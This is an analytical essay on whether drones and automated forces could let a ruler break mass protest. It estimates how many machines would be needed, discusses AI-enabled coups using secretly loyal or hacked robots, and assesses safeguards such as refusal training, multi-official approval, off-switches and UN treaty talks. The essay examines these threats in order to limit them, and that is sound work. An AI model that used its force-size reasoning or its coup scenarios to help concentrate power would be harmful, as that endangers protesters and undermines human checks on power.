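If the protesters' account is true, the crackdown at Rawalakot, in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, is the closest case so far to a government using armed drones to break a protest. The Joint Awami Action Committee (JAAC), a local protest coalition, had been demonstrating since June 2026 for cheaper electricity and wheat, better public services and more political autonomy. The authorities banned it under an anti-terrorism law.

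On November 5 security forces moved against the JAAC's protest camps. Seven people died and about 23 were injured, according to Outlook India's *Fresh Crackdown in PoK Leaves 7 Dead, 23 Injured; Drone Use Alleged* (2026). The JAAC said the forces had used heavy weapons and attacked with drones from several directions. An exiled Kashmiri party said a drone attack had set a house on fire, but cautioned that some reports, including one of four children's deaths, needed urgent verification, according to The Tribune's *UKPNP condemns firing, alleged drone attacks on protestors in Rawalakot* (2026). Over the next few days there were further claims that explosives had been dropped on homes.

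Indian Defense News' *PoK Protesters Allege Drone Strikes And Heavy Firing In Rawalakot* (2026) reports that Pakistani police said armed protesters had opened fire first. The police account it gives does not address the drones, and the article adds that nobody had independently verified the drone claims. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, an independent organisation, cited reports of dead and injured on both sides and called for talks. Those reports support the claim that there was deadly violence, but they do not establish what caused each death.

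These accounts call for caution because much of the detailed reporting comes from Indian outlets, and India claims the territory. Communications blackouts have also made the accounts harder for outsiders to check. The protesters have an interest in making the security forces look brutal, though IANS's *PoK violence* reports that the JAAC itself asked for an independent investigation and said that people should not present allegations as fact without evidence.

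The committee had made a similar claim in June, saying that a drone had dropped four explosive devices with timers on a sit-in and that people had removed them before they went off. Demonstrations continued in several towns, according to Zee News' *Asim Munir's army's brutal act* (2026), an Indian report that sides with the protesters. More demonstrations took place across the region after the November operation.

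Even if every claim about drones is true, the drones did not quickly suppress the movement, and they were used alongside two paramilitary forces and the local police in the November operation. If the claims are false, Rawalakot is another case of enforcers shooting at protest camps. Only an investigation with access to the sites and the wounded could settle whether the claims are true.

### What does a person still decide?

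A drone can do many things automatically without being an autonomous weapon. Ordinary camera drones can keep themselves steady, follow a set route and return to where they started. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were using some drones that could finish an attack after losing contact with the operator, but a person had usually picked the target first, so those are still remote-controlled weapons.

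| Case | Setting | Who chose the targets | People involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, from March 2025 | Fight against armed gangs | Operators watching live video | Nearly 200 contractors, plus an unknown number of police and soldiers; thousands of troops in late 2026 | Gangs less visible; no territory fully retaken in the first year; ground forces took ground in late 2026 |
| Kherson, from July 2024 | War between states | Drone operators | Unknown | Residents fled; Russia did not gain the right bank |
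| Bon To, October 2025 | Civil war | Those who ordered the attack and the pilot | Unknown | A deadly attack on a vigil; the war went on |
| Tirana, November 2026 | Protest | Probably police operators | More than 2,000 police in all; number flying drones unknown | Police protected government buildings; protesters planned to return |
| Rawalakot, November 2026 (drone use unconfirmed) | Protest | Unknown | Two paramilitary forces and local police, number unknown | Camps attacked; protests continued |

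Some weapons can already choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, developed decades ago, can search an area for enemy radar and attack it without an operator choosing which one. Autonomous attacks on people are much less well documented. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones as autonomous weapons that had been used against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not show that any of the drones had killed someone without a human choosing the target, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

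The newest machine in Haiti is a four-legged robot with a mounted weapon. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, posted a video from the Carrefour operation that shows it moving through a building, according to Independent en Español's *Militares locales e internacionales arrebatan territorio clave a las pandillas en Haití*. Someone nearby may have been steering it, and the article's description doesn't establish that it chose a target or fired.

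A radar is also much easier for a machine to find than a protest organiser, because it gives off a recognisable signal, while an organiser may look like anyone else in the street. General Xu made a similar complaint about the crowds in Beijing. An autonomous weapon that attacked everyone in a square would not need to identify organisers, but its violence would be indiscriminate. One that matched faces to a list might be more selective, but somebody would still have to decide who goes on the list.

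## How large would an automated force have to be?

Estimates of how many machines a ruler would need can differ by a factor of about a thousand, depending on whether the force has to grow with the population, with the number of places where people protest, or only with the few buildings that matter in a coup. The table applies each assumption to an invented country of 90 million people, about as many as Iran has, and treats one machine as equal to one enforcer.

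| The force grows with | Calculation | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants | 1,800,000 |
| Places with protests | 585 places, 100 machines in each | 58,500 |
| Seizing the capital | A few battalions | 1,000 to 3,000 |

Nobody devised any of these rules for machines facing protesters. The population figure comes from research on stabilising whole countries. The figure for places combines a count of protests in Iran with a guess about how many enforcers each protest would require, and the figure for the capital comes from a remark about military coups. Counting each machine as one enforcer is also arbitrary. A machine that needs no sleep might replace several guards working in shifts, while one that cannot question a prisoner might not fully replace even one police officer.

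### Twenty for every thousand

The population rule goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995). Quinlivan reasoned that a government has to protect and control people wherever they live, so the size of the force it needs depends much more on the population than on the number of guerrillas.

Quinlivan's article does not set a required force ratio, although people often quote 20 per 1,000 people as one. That is the ratio in his two highest cases, Northern Ireland and Malaya. In Malaya in 1952, the British had about 111,000 soldiers and full-time police for 5.5 million people. Counting the Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at once, would raise the ratio to nearly 60. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He thought that having enough troops was necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

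His other cases had far fewer members per 1,000 inhabitants. The American force that policed most of the U.S. zone of Germany after the Second World War had 2.2, which in a country of 90 million would be about 200,000 people. India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab used 5.7, which would be about 510,000. The same article could therefore support an estimate of 200,000 or one of 1.8 million.

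Punjab is probably the most relevant case for a ruler who relies on fear. The government was using its own forces at home, and human rights organisations accused them of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan remarked that even such a harsh campaign had needed large forces. But the militants in Punjab were armed, so we cannot infer from this case how many enforcers an equally harsh campaign would have needed against peaceful protesters.

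### Evidence against a fixed ratio

Later researchers have questioned whether any single ratio can predict success. Quinlivan had only 13 cases, and the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) says the larger datasets lacked the detailed troop numbers needed to test his conclusions. The institute assembled 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and analysed 83 of them. Outcomes closely followed the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten per insurgent nearly always won, although some won with fewer.

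That finding is hard to reconcile with Quinlivan's view that the number of guerrillas matters little, and it makes no sense for crowds. At ten enforcers per protester, a crowd of one million would require ten million enforcers. At Amritsar, each rifleman faced a hundred people or more.

In *Defeating Insurgencies with Minimal Force Ratios*, Blaha, a U.S. Army major, examined governments in Sri Lanka, El Salvador and Colombia that defeated insurgents with fewer than 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. These cases show that 20 per 1,000 is not a minimum. But Blaha chose them because the governments had won, so they cannot show how often forces that small fail.

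More troops do seem to help, and recent studies generally agree on this, as Woodford (2016) reports in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*. One statistical model puts the chance of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and at 75 per cent with 40. In the invented country, those ratios would mean 1.4 million and 3.6 million troops. On this evidence, a ruler with a smaller force is more likely to lose, but there is no number below which he is sure to lose. How much the risk grows is uncertain. Governments may send more troops to the hardest wars, which would make troops look less useful than they are. Governments that can raise large armies may also be stronger in other ways, which would make troops look more useful than they are.

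Iran's crackdown in January 2026 suggests that a government can suppress protest with less than half of Quinlivan's ratio, at least for a few weeks and not counting the police. But Iran's force could still have numbered close to 800,000 Revolutionary Guards and Basij members.

Basij members are also local, and research on insurgencies suggests that a force can be smaller when more of its members come from the country itself. An automated force might need to be larger than the human one unless cameras and files could supply what a militia member knows about his own street.

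### A force for every protest

The figure of 58,500 assumes that a ruler needs machines only where people are protesting, with 100 at each of the 585 places that monitors had recorded in Iran by mid-January 2026. If 100 were enough for each place, 58,500 would be an upper bound, because the protests did not all happen at the same time. Analysts counted 70 protests on January 2, which would need 7,000 machines, though there were surely more protests at the peak six days later. The 585 places were in 186 cities, so if one force of 100 could cover a whole city, a ruler would need 18,600 machines.

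But 100 machines per site may not be enough. Fifty riflemen emptied the Jallianwala Bagh, while 350 Bolivian police and soldiers could not hold a gas valve in a town of 4,000 people. With 350 machines at every site, the total would be about 205,000. A march through the middle of Tehran would also need far more machines than a sit-in outside a provincial office. An average is therefore a poor estimate of what the largest crowds would require, and those crowds are the most likely to bring down a government.

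The size of the force needed also depends on whether protesters can act together. The same machines can move from town to town if the protests fall on different days, but the ruler needs a separate force for each place if everyone comes out on the same evening. Good organisation can therefore make a movement much harder to disperse, even if neither the movement nor any single crowd grows.

This calculation covers only the force needed to disperse a crowd. It leaves out the weeks of arrests that followed in Iran and assumes the machines can leave once the crowd has gone.

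### A few battalions

The smallest estimate comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize a country using machines loyal only to them. It adds that a ruler would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions". A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so a few battalions might be 1,000 to 3,000 soldiers.

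The rest of that sentence adds a condition, that the plotters were able to prevent other forces from intervening. Forethought also gives examples of coups by forces even smaller than a battalion. Citing the political scientist Erica De Bruin, it mentions 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 who did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forethought suggests that other troops may stay out of a coup because they fear bloodshed, think the plotters have popular support, or do not understand what is happening until it is too late. In Gabon, however, French troops intervened and put the president back in office within days.

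Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, explained the logic in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers facing a coup mainly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore take a radio station and some important buildings and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who prefer the old government may go along because each thinks the others already have. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest would oppose it, because asking one another what they think is dangerous.

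Something similar might work on civilians. In Granovetter's model, people also wait to see what others do, and Davidson argues that the rest of society has little reason to resist a government that seems to have all the soldiers behind it. A small force might then deter protest by looking like part of a much bigger one. But this works only while people believe the bigger force exists. If everyone knew that the government had only 3,000 machines, people in most towns would know that none were nearby. Mass protest is also often a sign that people have stopped believing the government is too strong to challenge.

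The generals who took over the governments of Sudan and Myanmar still faced mass protests in 2021. A president facing a revolt, unlike a coup plotter, already controls the ministries and the radio station, so seizing them would not get protesters to go home.

The figure of 1,000 to 3,000 is best read as the size of a force that could take over a government when almost nobody fights back. Forethought does not claim that a few battalions can suppress a population. One of its invented scenarios has thousands of small drones patrolling a capital and "quashing any opposition", but Forethought gives no evidence that thousands would be enough.

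### Work other than shooting

All three estimates are about having enforcers in the right places, but a crackdown also involves other work, such as the sealing and searching that many of the troops in Beijing did. The next table gives a rough judgement of which jobs could be done by machines not much better than those of 2026 and which would still need people.

| Work | What machines could do | What would still need people |
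|---|---|---|
| Identifying protesters | Compare faces and search records | Deciding whom to look for, dealing with informers, checking mistakes |
| Arresting | Find and follow a person | Holding someone who struggles without killing him |
| Guarding | Watch doors and raise alarms | Feeding prisoners, treating the sick, stopping fights |
| Searching | Film streets and buildings | Going through homes, questioning families |
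| Repairing | Report their own faults | Most of the work with tools |
| Supplying | Plan deliveries and make some of them | Loading, producing spare parts, fixing breakdowns |
| Running services | Much office work | Hospital care, power lines, ports, water |

Machines are probably most useful for identifying people, which used to take many informers and clerks. This might let a ruler choose his victims more carefully with fewer staff. But a list of names is of limited use to a force that cannot make arrests. Such a force can kill or frighten the people listed, but it cannot question them about who else was involved.

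Guarding prisoners alone could take more people than the whole force in the smallest estimate. HRANA counted 53,552 arrests in Iran by mid-February 2026. Assuming one member of staff for every five prisoners, holding everyone arrested at once would take about 10,700 staff. The number would be lower if many prisoners were soon released. A ruler could avoid needing these guards by killing people instead of arresting them, but that level of violence has sometimes started wars.

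Keeping the country running is a much larger job. If the invented country has 30 million workers and one in ten goes on strike, the ruler has three million jobs to fill, more than the 1.8 million enforcers in the largest estimate. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power eventually handed it back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and would not cooperate.

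Forethought answers that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the strikers too, so strikes and civil disobedience might stop working. That follows if machines can do nearly all the work. Forethought's April 2025 report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought said then that this was far beyond the AI of the time. Office work might need no new machines on the streets, since many copies of one program can run in a data centre. But people or robots would still have to unload ships and repair water mains. A ruler who had replaced three million workers would own and depend on a large automated economy rather than a small automated force, and building that economy would take years of cooperation from the people he meant to replace.

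### New Delhi in 2026

In 2026, the Indian government added machines to a large human force when it responded to youth-led protests in New Delhi over graduate unemployment and changes to the electoral rolls. According to *Drones, AI and troops in New Delhi*, a commentary on the Polish defence news site Defence24, the authorities flew drones over the city and sent the video, along with footage from street and body-worn cameras, to facial-recognition systems. Police used these systems to identify organisers, and detained some of them before protests could form.

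The Delhi Police still needed thousands of reinforcements from the Central Reserve Police Force, a national paramilitary force, and army units stood by. The police relied on barricades and bans on assembly to break large gatherings into smaller ones. According to Defence24, the government contained the immediate threat to its buildings, but every battalion in the capital was unavailable for Kashmir or the Chinese border. If machines could already have replaced those battalions, India would have had a good reason to use them.

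This single commentary does not show how much the cameras contributed or that the thousands of extra police were necessary. A government with plenty of police may send extra officers as a precaution, and India was trying to contain the protests, not to frighten people by killing. The commentary is better evidence of how governments use these machines now than of the smallest force that could break mass protest.

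### The people behind the machines

An automated force also needs people to maintain and supply it. In an early online discussion of autonomous weapons, one commenter estimated that operating enough of them to control the United States would take 0.22 per cent of the Americans fit for military service. The commenter did not know how many more people it would take to maintain and supply the weapons, so he or she doubled the figure to 0.44 per cent.

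Here, "under half a per cent" means an army of more than 500,000 people. A country of 90 million with the same proportion of people fit for service would need about 150,000, or almost 400,000 if the percentage applied to the whole population. Both numbers are far larger than a few battalions, and larger than the 58,500 machines in the estimate based on protest sites. The figure is a guess based on another guess, so it should not carry much weight.

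Another commenter objected that a weapon that chooses its own targets still needs people to fuel it, load it and decide where to send it. The U.S. Air Force has said that keeping one large remote-controlled drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for a mission by a fighter aircraft with a pilot on board. A reply pointed out that the fighter's mission lasts only a few hours, so the drone needs fewer people per hour in the air. Removing the pilot from the aircraft therefore saved labour, but most of the work on the ground remained.

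Smaller machines such as Haiti's quadcopters probably need far fewer people, though the government there has not said how many. If one person could look after ten machines, the 58,500 would need 5,850 people on duty at a time, or about 17,500 across three shifts. At the same ratio, 1.8 million machines would need 540,000 people across three shifts. Better machines could greatly reduce these numbers, especially if they could repair one another, but until then a ruler who wants more machines also needs more people to look after them.

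## Would it be enough that machines do not refuse orders?

An automated force might need thousands of people to look after it, but few of them would have to shoot anyone, which is its main attraction for a ruler. If crackdowns fail mainly because enforcers refuse orders, machines that obey remove the main obstacle, and a fairly small force might break mass protest where some large armies have failed.

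Machines that cannot refuse orders could deter protest before they fired a shot. People who join a dangerous protest may hope that the soldiers will change sides, which makes it easier to go first. If they know that the force facing them cannot defect, more of them may stay at home. Soldiers may also desert a ruler who seems about to fall, as Bangladesh's army did in 2024, but machines would keep firing.

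How much obedient machines would help a government depends on how often crackdowns fail because people refuse orders. The paratroopers in Gwangju and the soldiers at the Gaza fence obeyed, and protesters came back anyway. Other crackdowns succeeded despite a refusal, as when General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops into Beijing and someone else did. Obedient machines would have made the most difference in places like Belgrade in 2000, where the police and army as a whole would not shoot.

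### How the argument developed

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made a version of this argument to the UN. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise the population at large. He noted that others had said robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. He expected autonomous weapons to spread beyond the battlefield because drones already had. Haiti's armed drones fit that prediction, although people still choose their targets.

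Heyns gave domestic use only a few sentences. Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, examined the politics of it in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She used a theory developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, in which a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition" of people whose support he needs. This coalition includes the people who carry out his violence, and they can always ask for more money or status. He would not have to reward autonomous weapons. Roff thought that linking the weapons to systems that track people's movements and online activity might also frighten the rest of the coalition into supporting him.

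Roff considered the objection that a leader also needs a large bureaucracy, whose members expect something in return. She accepted this, but replied that every earlier system of oppression had relied on people, who are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so past experience might be a poor guide. She also considered the objection that people eventually rise up against constant terror, and answered that whether they did would depend on the leader's technology and on whether he had foreign aid or other easy money. Her answer is reasonable, but it leaves open whether automated violence would work.

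An unnamed commenter replied to Roff with a version that needs much less technology. Even if riot-control robots still required a lot of human supervision, there could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and digital records would show what each operator did. The operators could also work unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists. The ruler could then use reluctant operators and would need firm loyalty only from the guards.

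The same commenter suggested that robots might suppress protest without giving it powerful symbols. A police officer who fears for his life may shoot, but nobody has to shoot to protect a robot, so the government could rely more on nonlethal force. That could avoid the anger that brought people out in Gwangju, but it also wouldn't create the fear that killing does. The argument therefore supports replacing riot police with machines, and offers little support for the idea that a few killings would be enough.

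Two works from 2025 extended the argument to much more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that security forces can restrain a government even without refusing particular orders. If a government treats them badly, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Automation would weaken this restraint too. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put real pressure on the government.

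Forethought says people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. But its report also gives rulers a reason to be wary of machines. Someone who hacked robots, or secretly programmed them to be loyal to him, might use them to stage a coup, even if the robots would not start one themselves. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with robots would therefore have to worry about his software suppliers instead. Neither of these 2025 works measures how often refusals have decided the outcome of a crackdown.

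### Who could still refuse?

The most direct objection is that the people who give the orders, operate the machines and repair them could still refuse. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* predicted that automation would reduce the number of people needed to operate military vehicles and aircraft, but that the number needed to maintain them would probably rise.

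Defenders of the argument can reply that the operators and technicians are fewer than soldiers would be, and easier to select and supervise. A soldier who does not want to kill can aim over people's heads, and his officer may never be able to prove it, whereas an operator's equipment can record exactly where he aimed. Distance probably also makes refusal less likely, because a technician who replaces a motor in a hangar does not see the crowd and can tell himself that he only repaired a machine.

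Using fewer people also makes each one more important. If ten of 1,000 soldiers refuse to fire, the ruler loses ten rifles, but if ten of 100 operators refuse and each controls ten machines, he loses 100 machines. However, a supervisor might reassign those machines within minutes, and the operators would not be in the street, where protesters could talk to them. On balance, remote control seems likely to make large-scale defection harder, provided the ruler can find and keep a loyal core.

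People who will obey are hard to identify, because those who plan to refuse have every reason to hide it. The night before Sheikh Hasina lost power, her commanders were still promising to hold Dhaka. A small, carefully chosen guard can also become a danger to the ruler. Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered several of the emperors it was supposed to protect, and in 193 it sold the throne to the highest bidder. A handful of people who controlled all the machines might be tempted to do the same.

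### Strikes and divided elites

A government whose weapons obey can still fall if people stop working or its leading supporters abandon it. People usually reply that AI will eventually do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose bargaining power once employers have AI alternatives. They also compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Such "rentier states" need less from their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to the public, and they can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

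The comparison with oil also shows a weakness in the reply. Iran in 1978 was a major oil exporter with a large, well-equipped army. Strikes by oil workers had nearly stopped its exports by the end of the year, and the shah fell within weeks. Oil money had made his government less dependent on most Iranians but very dependent on the few who produced the oil. A government that got its income from AI might depend in the same way on the people who run power stations and data centres, unless machines could do those jobs too.

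Replacing strikers throughout an economy would take robots far more capable than those of 2026. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. But it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks.

Divisions among a ruler's allies are harder to prevent by automation. Ministers and generals may abandon him because they expect to lose their money or their lives if they stay. Roff replies that the ruler can use the machines to intimidate them, and Forethought thinks that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could eventually replace even his closest allies. But allies who expect to be replaced soon have a strong reason to remove him while they still can, particularly if some of them control part of the automated force.

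### Jamming, hacking and mistakes

Machines can fail when people would not. The Defense Science Board listed communication links, cyberattacks and a lack of self-defence among the main external weaknesses of uncrewed systems, and software errors and fragile hardware among the main internal ones. Copies of the same program also tend to have the same faults, whereas a thousand soldiers will rarely all make the same mistake at once. Forethought warns that a few shared vulnerabilities could compromise most of an automated army.

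These problems may only delay the use of machines. In Ukraine, jamming led both armies to adopt drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Protesters have far less equipment than an army, so machines used against them might not need to be nearly as reliable. A ruler prepared to kill indiscriminately also does not need machines that can tell people apart, except to spare his own police and officials. If a single fault made the machines shoot at the wrong people, he could lose many supporters.

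The table shows which replies could work with technology like that of 2026. The last column is a judgement.

| Objection | Reply | AI that the reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and officers can refuse | They are few, and a ruler can choose and watch them | Little or none; remote control is enough |
| Technicians can refuse | Machines could repair one another | Robots far beyond those of 2026 |
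| Workers can strike | Machines could do their jobs | AI and robots far beyond those of 2026, except for some office work |
| Allies can abandon the ruler | He could intimidate them, and later replace them | Little for some intimidation; far more advanced AI for replacing them |
| Enemies can jam or hack the machines | Better links, security and autonomy | Partly available in 2026; security remains uncertain |
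| Machines make mistakes | A brutal ruler can tolerate many of them | Less than careful policing would need |

The commenter's version, with remote operators under guard, therefore needs the least new technology. It would help most with dispersing crowds. Nearly all the replies about governing a country that refuses to cooperate depend on machines that did not exist in 2026. This limit may be temporary. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

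### Would safeguards work?

Machines could be designed to refuse some orders, as soldiers can. Forethought proposes training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to take part in coups. It says that existing military AI simply follows instructions and that its operators are responsible for staying within the law. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon would sometimes have to refuse an order even if a commander insisted it was legal. Armies may not want weapons that can refuse their orders, especially in a war.

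This safeguard has a more basic weakness when the targets are protesters, because governments often change the law before they shoot. Beijing was under martial law when the army opened fire, and Dyer had banned gatherings in Amritsar. A machine that followed only national law might treat a martial-law order as valid. It would need to apply human rights law even when its own government disagreed. That law allows deliberate killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Forethought admits that nobody knows how AI should act when authorities dispute what the law is. In one of its invented scenarios, developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first.

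A simpler rule would forbid the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. A government might accept this more easily than a complete ban, because it could still use the weapons in war. But the same weapons could be used at home, and they could not tell citizens from foreigners by looking at a crowd. The rule would also not cover remote-controlled weapons, so a government could comply by having an operator approve each target, even if he approved hundreds in an hour.

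Human approval can become a formality. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including Russia's Sfera, which uses facial recognition, and Israel's Lavender, which helped select people for air strikes in Gaza. They found that human oversight could become worthless when people did not follow the rules, and that some safeguards existed mainly for show. These problems appeared in democracies as well as autocracies, and systems run by security and military institutions often escaped formal oversight altogether. The study relied on public information about systems that are often secret, and none of the six was a weapon used on a crowd.

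Another proposal, from Forethought, is to pass orders to military AI through several officers or require several senior officials to approve them, possibly with a veto for judges. In an invented example, five officials vote on whether to use lethal force, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do.

| Rule | Chance of refusal for each official | Chance that the order goes through |
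|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 30% | 17% |
| Three of the five must approve | 30% | 84% |
| All five must approve, after the ruler has appointed loyalists | 5% | 77% |

Splitting control can therefore be a strong or a very weak safeguard, depending on the voting rule and on who appoints the officials. The example also overstates the protection by assuming that each official decides alone. In a real crisis they would watch one another, and the first to refuse might expect to go to prison. Roff's commenter suggested using cryptography to control which commands the machines accept. This could stop a ruler from skipping the vote, but he could still threaten the officials.

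It might also help if armies used AI from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends, so that no single company could make the whole force secretly loyal to itself. But one developer may be well ahead of the others, and armies will want the best system.

An independent off-switch would let someone outside the chain of command, such as a court or parliament, disable the machines. It would have to work even if the ruler controlled the courthouse and the telephone network. A weapon designed to keep operating when an enemy jams its radio might also miss the signal to stop. Engineers could instead build machines that shut down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. But a foreign enemy could then disable the whole army by blocking that permission, so generals would have a serious reason to oppose the design.

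All these safeguards work best if they are in place before a ruler wants to remove them. Forethought argues that even imperfect ones would help, because some leaders would try to seize power only if it looked easy, and other powerful people might defend the rules. That seems plausible in a country with independent courts and rival parties. But Forethought says its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, and many governments that have killed large numbers of protesters were not democracies.

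The legal scholar Scott Veitch, who is more pessimistic about using law at all, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI is escaping legal categories such as intention and responsibility, so courts cannot hold it to account. This seems too strong for a weapon used on a crowd, because a court could try whoever bought the machine, armed it and sent it there in the ordinary way. The greater difficulty is that trials usually have to wait until the government has fallen, as they did in Ukraine.

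### What the UN talks would cover

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted them to spend the next year negotiating a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

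The conference ended early on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It decided instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

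About 100 countries supported making binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

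The draft's wording grew weaker on the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports.

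Even a binding protocol might not apply to police who use autonomous weapons on protesters. The convention covers wars between states and, for states that accept a 2001 amendment, civil wars. The amended text, reproduced by the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". So the rules might cover a government fighting rebels, as in Myanmar, but not one shooting unarmed demonstrators. The amendment allows later protocols to set a different scope, so the members could include policing if they all agreed.

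International law already treats war and policing differently for other weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control. Human rights law applies to policing, and Heyns thought autonomous weapons would have particular trouble meeting its stricter limits on killing. A separate Human Rights Watch report calls for a treaty, based partly on human rights, to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty if states negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they could still refuse to join it.

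### What AI developers allow

AI companies can also restrict what governments do with their products, but these rules have changed quickly. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, but still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

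A US dispute in February 2026 tested how much such terms can achieve. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then moved to exclude the company from defence work, and OpenAI announced an agreement that it said ruled out similar uses. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered AI not yet reliable enough to control them, so better models might weaken its objection.

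Forethought puts some hope in contracts of this kind because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. But the government can look for another supplier, or use a model that anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. It may not need an advanced model. Remote-controlled drones like Haiti's can operate without one, and police forces can buy facial-recognition software from many companies that make neither chatbots nor weapons.
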